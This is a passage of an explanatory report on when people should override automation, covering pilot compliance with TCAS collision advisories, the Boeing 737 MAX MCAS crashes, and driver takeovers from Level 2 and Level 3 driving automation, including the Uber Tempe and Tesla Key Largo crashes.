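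This rule covers a whole class of cases, and the test for overrides helps explain why it is so strict. Following an unnecessary advisory to level off wastes a little time and disrupts the controller's plans, while rejecting a correct one can kill everyone on two aircraft. If the second harm is 1,000 times the first, an override makes sense only when the pilot is more than 99.9% sure that the advisory is wrong. The harms are not always so unequal, since IATA and EUROCONTROL acknowledge that TCAS can cause a near-collision in certain combinations of events. But a pilot with five seconds to react has little chance of recognising such a combination.

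The exception covers dangers that the crew can usually confirm from their instruments. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS. TCAS applies part of this priority automatically, so pilots do not always have to. It issues no descend advisories below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no resolution advisories at all below about 1,000 feet or while a ground or wind shear warning is active.

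Even when the exception applies, pilots may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Law compares two Boeing 737s that received climb advisories at 37,000 feet, the highest altitude approved for that model. One pilot decided he could not climb and instead descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The second pilot managed to climb only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation gained by the conflicting aircraft's descent.

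The rule has not been applied uniformly. NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, reported that American guidance let pilots disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft. It also reported that pilots in the United States followed 65 to 70% of the advisories that required a manoeuvre.

### How often pilots comply

The most detailed public evidence comes from European radar. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed 12 months of traffic over western and central Europe for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their advisories to radar stations on the ground, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since shorter ones may end before a pilot can respond.

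Their main measure, Method A, was whether the aircraft's vertical speed was in the required range eight seconds after the advisory. For a climb advisory, the range was roughly 1,200 to 2,200 feet a minute. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction on 34%. The percentages exclude 144 advisories that the researchers could not score because the radar messages did not include the speed limit.

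The second figure is alarming, but most of it probably reflects the scoring method. Level-off advisories accounted for 315 of the 348 "opposite" responses. TCAS often issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond. Consider a pilot who is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when the advisory arrives. ICAO's standard allows five seconds to react and then expects an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. After eight seconds, the pilot has had three seconds to slow the climb:

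2,100 − (3 × 483) = about 650 feet a minute

The aircraft is still climbing, so Method A counts this as an opposite response, even though the pilot has followed the standard exactly.

Method B, which the researchers added in a later edition, allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory.

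| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |
| Advisories scored | 1,032 | 894 |

After 12 seconds, the two methods give almost the same compliance rate, 55% and 54%, which suggests that Method A was largely penalising pilots for the time a manoeuvre takes. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount opposite responses, but say that only recordings from the aircraft could show whether it does. IATA now recommends Method B to airlines, but the higher figure of 34% had already spread by then. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), quoted it and called the trend alarming.

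Compliance was still poor by the more lenient method, especially for advisories that required a climb or descent, of which pilots fully followed only about a third. Aircraft in level flight are the clearest test because they have no climb or descent to reverse. Of the 38 that received a climb or descend advisory, 24 showed no response after eight seconds, and only two met Method B's standard.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. Among close encounters with a descend advisory, the five aircraft that followed it passed an average of 393 feet vertically from the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet for the nine that did not respond. One aircraft that ignored a climb advisory passed with 24 feet of vertical separation. Level-off advisories showed no clear pattern, probably because many of those aircraft would have levelled off safely anyway.

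The argument about coordinated manoeuvres also applies to only a minority of encounters. In 84%, only one aircraft received an advisory, either because the other had no TCAS or because one manoeuvre was enough. But a crew cannot rely on knowing which kind of encounter they are in, so this gives them little reason to improvise.

### Why seeing the other aircraft is a weak reason

The radar study measured what pilots did, and an earlier survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA asked them why. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, reports that the survey received 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries and covered the five years to 2017. Pilots did not follow an estimated 11% of advisories.

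That is far below the 45% that fell short under Method B, but close to the 10% with no response or an opposite one. Perhaps pilots do not consider a slow or weak response non-compliance. But the samples differ and the survey was voluntary, so the match could be a coincidence.

The most common reason pilots did not follow an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by sight or not to follow the advisory. Advisories that ended before the pilot could respond accounted for 15%, and being close to the ground for 11%. The survey's analysts judged that about 38% of the cases might have had a legitimate reason, such as terrain, another warning or a false advisory, but they did not accept seeing the other aircraft as legitimate.

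A pilot who rejects an advisory because they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter crew were not overriding an advisory. They had told the controller that they could see the jet, but investigators could not establish whether they had seen it or mistaken another aircraft for it, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026).

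Pilots can also identify the correct aircraft but misjudge its movement. Law describes a BAe 146 pilot who saw a 747 nearby and descended to avoid it, despite an advisory to climb. The 747 was descending too, but its nose was pointing up, which made the descent hard to see. The controller had also given the BAe 146 pilot misleading information about the 747's altitude. The aircraft passed 100 feet vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally from each other. The Japanese investigators thought it practically impossible, at cruising speed and altitude, to judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it was very close.

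Pilots have better reason to trust their eyes near airports, where aircraft fly more slowly and often pass close together on purpose. About 46% of the advisories that surveyed pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet. When aircraft approach closely spaced parallel runways, local procedures may let crews switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. That seems safer than rejecting an advisory after it sounds, because the crew decide in advance and TCAS does not coordinate a manoeuvre they will not fly.

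Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews followed few climb advisories at any altitude, and only 14% of those above 29,000 feet, as measured by Method A. Seeing the other aircraft therefore cannot explain all the non-compliance, although many pilots assume that crews ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can see the traffic.

### Finding and reducing non-compliance

After an advisory, the crew must tell the controller about any departure from their clearance and file a safety report when they land. Some crews don't, so airlines also analyse data from the aircraft's recorders. Software searches each flight for advisories, and an analyst checks how quickly the pilots responded and whether they reached the required vertical speed. The report and the flight data together give an unusually complete record of an override, because they include both the pilots' reasons and measurements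 of what they did.

Airlines usually protect pilots' identities in this monitoring to encourage cooperation. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe a process in which a designated "gatekeeper" privately asks crews for a report if they have not filed one. If a crew refuses, a group that includes a pilots' representative typically decides whether to remove their anonymity. Otherwise, the recommended follow-up is to review an animated replay of the flight with the crew and give them simulator training if they need it.

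Airlines rarely publish the results, so the radar study is very useful despite its limitations. More recent figures do not replace it. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, shows that the number of reported advisories was stable from 2022 to 2024, but not how pilots responded. IATA's *SIRM Insights* (2025) describes an analysis of airline data up to March 2024, but gives no compliance rate and says that too few airlines contributed. IATA planned to add Method B to its data-sharing system in 2025, but no compliance rate for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public yet.

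The existing records have already changed training. The survey found that pilots respond better in real encounters if their simulator sessions include unannounced advisories. It also found that training covered some of the less common advisories only about 30% of the time. Practice matters because real advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, calculated one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one about every eight years.

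Engineers also changed the system. An older version used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Monitoring showed that some pilots did the opposite, so version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Version 7.1 can also reverse an advisory in encounters like the one over Japan, which the version on those aircraft could not. SKYbrary describes a reversal in 2011, when a Finnair crew kept another Boeing 757 in sight and continued descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew were already following an advisory to descend, which TCAS reversed to a climb. A successor, ACAS Xa, chooses advisories from a table that engineers optimised using a statistical model of air traffic. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it gained approval for European airspace in March 2025.

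The most direct remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus built this into the A380 and A350, partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to a press report carried by 50SkyShades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist*. On aircraft without this function, pilots must disconnect the autopilot to follow an advisory. On aircraft with it, IFALPA and IFATCA advise pilots to leave the autopilot connected and watch the manoeuvre closely, so a crew that does nothing complies by default. The radar study did not compare aircraft with and without the function, so it provides no evidence of how much this helps.

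## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation the pilots had to defeat

Pilots must almost always follow collision warnings, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners needed to override a different automated system. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused a flight control function to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The night before one of the crashes, another crew had experienced the same fault on that aircraft and landed safely.

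### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had an automated function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the engines' effect by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down (nose-down trim). It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

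The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, explains the consequences. When the reading was too high, MCAS trimmed nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt or reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel. MCAS then reset, because Boeing assumed the pilot would have brought the aircraft fully back into balance. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS again after each correction by the pilot.

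On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the first activation moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Three uncorrected activations of that size would have moved it to the nose-down limit.

### How a crew could stop it

The trim switches overrode only one activation at a time. To turn off automatic trim altogether, the pilots had to use the cutout switches next to the thrust levers. These cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they could then trim only by turning a wheel by hand.

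The order of these steps mattered because a pilot who used the cutout switches while the nose was still trimmed well down had to keep pulling on the control column until someone had turned the trim wheel far enough by hand. Balancing the aircraft with electric trim first would leave little to correct.

Boeing expected crews to follow an existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", meaning a stabiliser that moves without the pilots' command. The steps were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. A crew could do this without having heard of MCAS, as long as they recognised its behaviour as a runaway.

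When a 737's nose drops, pilots naturally pull the column back, which normally interrupts nose-down trim. But MCAS had to be able to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing suspended this protection whenever MCAS was active.

### The crew that stopped it

On 28 October 2018, an engineer replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high. The installation test can detect such an error, but the engineer did not record the readings, and KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, found that photographs offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

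The aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta that night. At take-off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side and continued until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and the standby set, decided his own were wrong, and handed over control. A Lion Air Group pilot travelling in the cockpit then noticed the aircraft was diving.

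After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches. A few minutes later he restored power, and the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This crew had some advantages. The captain knew about the new sensor, he was free to diagnose the fault because someone else was flying, and a third pilot was watching. Even so, the automatic trimming did not stop until more than two minutes after he made an urgency call to air traffic control.

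He decided to continue to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. That was an unusual choice. Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick shaker activations between 2001 and 2018, including this one. Crews turned back on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued on five. (It did not know what the last crew decided.)

#### What the maintenance log left out

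After landing, the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the control column's artificial feel had come on. He did not report the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of those faults, or his use of the cutout switches to override the automation.

The engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft after both systems passed their tests. According to KNKT, only the procedure for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors would have fixed the fault. The MAX should have had an alert for this disagreement, but because of a software mistake it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Lion Air had not, so the captain did not see the alert and could not report it.

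He did write in a report to the airline's safety department that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, had been running in the wrong direction. The department acknowledged his report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at 4 a.m. for a flight that was not on his original schedule. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the airspeed and altitude warnings followed. The first officer asked the controller to confirm their altitude, but the controller's display almost certainly showed data sent by the aircraft, so this was not an independent check.

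About two minutes into the flight, the crew retracted the flaps and MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from activating. There is no sign that the crew understood why this helped. They later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

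The captain countered these activations with the trim switches and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer began reading it nearly four minutes after the captain first asked for its memorised steps. The runaway stabiliser checklist was in the same handbook, but neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway.

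The captain then asked the first officer to take control and turned to the radio. The published cockpit transcript contains no mention of the captain's earlier trimming. In the minute after the first officer accepted control, the system trimmed nose-down for a total of about 24 seconds, and he trimmed nose-up for about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds (42 kg) of force. Certification tests allow no more than 75 pounds, and only for a short two-handed pull. He exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK, 18 seconds before the recording ended.

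The captain had overridden MCAS many times but had not switched it off, so the flight's safety depended on whoever was flying continuing to override it. In December 2018, investigators recreated the flight in Boeing's simulator. When they used only short bursts of electric trim, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column, but the runaway stabiliser procedure solved the problem. They also struggled to complete the airspeed checklist, even though they knew what they were studying.

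### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which assisted both investigations, describes the flight in its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down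 for nine seconds.

The captain only partly corrected this movement. He fully corrected the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them. They did this after only two activations, so they recognised the problem at least as quickly as the crew who had landed safely in Jakarta.

But the crew now had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary findings, they found that trimming by hand was not working. Air presses harder on the stabiliser as speed increases, and pulling back on the column adds to the load, so the trim wheel had probably become too stiff to turn.

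About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had restored power to it. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft pitched down. Restoring power went against the FAA's instruction, but it gave the crew back their only powered way to trim the nose up. MCAS used the same motor, and no cockpit switch could disable MCAS without also disabling the pilots' electric trim.

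### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots stopping MCAS if it malfunctioned. Aircraft makers classify failures by their effects, with stricter requirements for worse classes. A "catastrophic" failure, which prevents continued safe flight and landing, must have a probability of one in a billion or less. A "hazardous" failure can create so much workload that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", one class below hazardous.

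Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, where necessary, follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance supported the assumption about timing by treating heavy control forces after a failure as short-lived, on the grounds that the pilot would act immediately to reduce them.

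One failure Boeing assessed was equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim, and certification rules also use three seconds of trim movement to test handling. The first activations in the two crashes lasted nine and ten seconds. However, Boeing also tested a full activation in the simulator, letting the stabiliser move to MCAS's limit and beyond before the pilots responded, and they could recover with the column alone. The tests were unrealistic mainly because they did not reproduce the other things happening in the cockpit during the crashes.

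Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure that could cause it, so its test pilots faced no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

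Regulators had known about the general problem for years. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry found that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. It called for better ways to test assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures.

In March 2016, during development, Boeing also raised the maximum stabiliser movement for MCAS at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" classification. It reasoned that high-speed activations were more dangerous, and the limit there had barely changed. This may have been sound for a single activation, but when a stuck sensor caused repeated activations, the new limit left much less room for an incomplete correction.

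### What makes an override workable

All three crews had the authority to stop MCAS and the switches to do it, but an override also depends on what the crew know, what they can recognise, how much time they have and whether they can control the aircraft afterwards.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training. To judge whether an override is justified, pilots must first estimate how likely the system is to be wrong, which they can hardly do for a system they have never heard of. The crew who landed safely managed without this knowledge. But after the flight their captain, unaware of MCAS, attributed the movements to the speed trim system, and the next crew got no useful warning.

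The fault was also hard to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed against it and started again after a pause. The simulator team noted that MCAS behaved much like the speed trim system, whose movements pilots see in normal flight. The loudest alarms indicated a different problem, and the Lion Air crew spent most of their flight on its checklist.

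The crew's actions partly determined how much time they had. By trimming fully after each activation, the Lion Air captain gained several minutes, though he had little attention left for a diagnosis. After he handed over control, the aircraft went from roughly balanced to almost fully nose-down in less than 50 seconds. A design that needs a person to take over must therefore give them time to understand what is happening. The same applies when drivers take over from automated cars.

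The Ethiopian crew identified and used the right switches, but were then physically unable to turn the trim wheel. Because a switch may work as designed and still leave the crew unable to control the aircraft, a safety assessment should test the whole sequence, from the first alarm to stable flight, under the forces and speeds that the failure could produce.

### How far the pilots contributed

The investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause of both crashes but disagreed about the pilots. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that these included a lack of proper pilot training. The first officer's records partly support this. Instructors noted that he had difficulty with manual flying in 2016 and misunderstood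 stall recovery in 2017, although he later passed his checks.

The Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), they concluded that repeated MCAS inputs had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive. American and French investigators objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. When the Ethiopian report came out without the American comments, the NTSB (2022) published them itself.

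The NTSB accepted that MCAS had caused the unwanted nose-down movements. But it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, as AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explains. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of engine thrust. Both criticisms have merit, because more electric trim before the cutout would have left less to correct with the trim wheel, and less thrust would have limited the aircraft's speed and therefore the load on the stabiliser.

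A skilled crew could probably have saved either aircraft, at least early on, but certification has to account for how ordinary crews respond under stress. Of the three crews who faced this fault, only one regained lasting control, and it had a third pilot in the cockpit. Although three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, they show that Boeing should not have counted on pilots to respond correctly. Better training would have helped, but a single faulty sensor could still have started the sequence.

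### The redesign and the rules since

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The redesigned MCAS operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and it activates only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited its movement so that pilots can always override it by pulling on the column. These changes make the pilots' task much easier, and pilots no longer need to override MCAS in most sensor failures. With only two sensors, the system cannot identify which one is wrong, but this matters little because MCAS can stay off when they disagree.

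A failed sensor can still produce false stall and airspeed warnings, so the alerts also needed attention. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all large airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond to it promptly. It also asked for better methods for testing such assumptions and for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

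In 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and human factors evaluation. The FAA certified the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, in August 2026 and said its review had covered human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). On 20 October 2026 it certified the largest version, the MAX 10, which was the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). These approvals show that the FAA now examines the issue more closely, but they do not show whether it has the general method for predicting pilots' responses that the 2002 study found missing.

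The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system to catch false readings. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the company's deputy chief pilot for the 737 says the system will greatly simplify the long checklist pilots now face after a sensor problem. Pilots will also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. This would have helped the crew who flew to Jakarta, whose captain said the stick shaker's noise made communication difficult. On an earlier flight in Boeing's records, a crew had pulled a circuit breaker to stop the shaker.

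From October 2027, the FAA cannot issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without these improvements. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the aircraft they already fly.

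## Drivers taking over from driving automation

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, but car drivers usually get no training in their car's automation and may have only a few seconds to act when it fails. A carmaker that counts on drivers to step in is making the kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots, even though drivers have far less practice.

### Who is driving at Level 2 and Level 3

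SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (no driver needed anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may watch a video but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. Level 4 cars need nobody at the wheel within their limits, though people may advise them remotely.

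At Level 2, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, often with no warning, while a Level 3 car has to detect its limits early enough for a distracted person to resume driving. The controls also work differently between the two levels. The right-hand column below follows UNECE's Regulation No 157 for automated lane keeping.

| Driver's action | Typical Level 2 car | Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
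| Steers | Overrides the automatic steering and often switches it off | Overrides the steering if the driver turns the wheel hard enough for long enough |
| Brakes | Usually switches the system off | Overrides the speed control and, if the driver's hands are off the wheel, triggers a takeover request |
| Accelerates | Makes the car go faster than the system would, usually with automatic steering still on | May override the speed control, but the car must still meet the regulation's safety requirements |

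When a driver presses the accelerator at Level 2, the car can keep doing part of the driving, and the driver may not know which part.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and the hazard. A 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues made seven seconds a common time budget in later studies.

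Across the 129 studies compared in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. These figures are from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review from Delft University of Technology, which also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with a mean of 1.14 seconds. Test drivers paid to watch the road probably respond faster than ordinary drivers watching a film, so the 1.14-second mean is a poor guide for designing a Level 3 car.

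Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and these drivers matter most for safety. A car that allowed exactly the average time would leave many drivers no time to avoid the hazard.

The clearest way to speed up takeovers is to alert the driver. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, linked alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, and each extra second of time budget to a takeover time 1.8% longer. Drivers given more time therefore use a little of it to respond and keep most of it for the manoeuvre. For example, a driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds with a five-second budget would take about three seconds with a ten-second budget, leaving seven seconds for the manoeuvre instead of 2.3.

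According to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025), researchers still disagree about how much other activities delay drivers in taking over, although complex tasks generally cause longer delays than watching videos or resting. The Delft review found that people generally respond faster in urgent situations, but the meta-analysis associated urgent requests with 37% longer takeover times.

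### Regaining the wheel and regaining an understanding of the road

A driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing what is in the next lane. Takeover time is therefore a poor measure of how well the driver took over, and a very short time can be a bad sign. Across the 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes.

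*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) measured takeover quality more directly. In a driving simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, seven seconds before they would have driven into a collision ahead. They had been doing a memory task of varying difficulty, and had to change lanes in traffic of 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

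No drivers crashed, but those in heavier traffic braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to crashing. Drivers given harder memory tasks also came closer to crashing, but did not brake or steer significantly harder. In the meta-analysis, however, heavier traffic shortened takeover times. Traffic may make drivers respond sooner while making the manoeuvre harder.

Liang and colleagues also found that takeovers went best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first input, with little difference between the two. They suggest adding a margin of this size to each driver's predicted takeover time. However, every driver had the same seven seconds, so those with six seconds left were those who had responded within about one second, and they may have been better drivers or more alert. The experiment therefore does not show that a slow driver would do equally well if given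 more time.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking, questionnaires and a statistical model to study what made 466 experimental takeovers good or bad. Drivers who understood the situation better reacted faster, especially in their first, reflexive movements. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the moment. A warning sound can improve the first reaction but does not reduce the demands of driving on a crowded road.

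Even drivers who see a hazard may wait too long to override the car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 people driving through a town at 30 mph, with and without hands-off automation, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect any hazards, so the drivers knew that only they could prevent a crash.

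With automation on, drivers looked at most hazards as early as when they were driving manually, and at one of them earlier, but they acted later. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers typically braked or steered 0.58 seconds before the pedestrian became an actual hazard, while drivers using automation did so 0.39 seconds after. Across the three kinds of hazard, drivers using automation responded between 0.6 and just over one second later. At the speed they were travelling, a car covers about 13 metres in a second.

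This failure is hard to detect, because a camera pointed at the driver's eyes would have shown nothing wrong. One possible explanation is that manual drivers adjust their speed continuously, while drivers using automation have to make a separate decision to intervene. The drivers using automation may also have been waiting for the car to respond, but they had little reason to do so after being told that it couldn't.

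### When the car does not ask

The most dangerous failures at Level 2 are silent ones, in which the car keeps driving without alerting the driver. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers would catch such a failure after getting used to a reliable system. At the Technical University of Munich, 45 people drove a simulated commute five times over about two weeks. The car tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away for too long.

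For 22 of the drivers, the automation worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. It then failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had almost six seconds between the sign and the barrier. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the eight hit the barrier.

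The other 23 had faced five takeovers on every drive, each with four seconds' warning. They trusted the system less and reacted faster to the silent failure. Fifteen acted after the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed.

Practice at taking over seems to help, but the researchers tested the two groups in separate studies several months apart and did not randomly assign people to them. The participants were also mostly young men. Still, the result is worrying because the failure was easy to see and the car was moving slowly. Both groups looked away from the road only about 20% of the time, so the eye monitoring kept them fairly attentive, as measured by where they looked.

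### Tempe, 2018

The first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car was Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber car hit on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system, and one operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last few seconds:

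| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian. It then kept changing its classification, and each change discarded the record of her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but suppressed braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The car began to slow down and sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turned the wheel, which ended automated driving |

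The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked less than a second later.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the pause began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with this braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

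The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber's design depended entirely on the operator during the second when the car would not brake, yet the company did little to check that operators were watching. It had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed its cabin camera footage. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes.

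Designers can be tempted by a measure like the pause because unneeded braking is common and annoying, and removing it made Uber's car much more pleasant to test. Harm from a missed pedestrian is rare but enormous. Uber could justify risking that harm to avoid unneeded braking only if the operator was nearly always ready to act, and it had little evidence of that.

### Key Largo, 2019: an override the driver did not intend

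On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Level 2 Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

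McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control but left the automatic steering on, so the car did not slow down as it might otherwise have. But Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million* reports that McGee testified he had believed the car would brake if it detected an obstacle.

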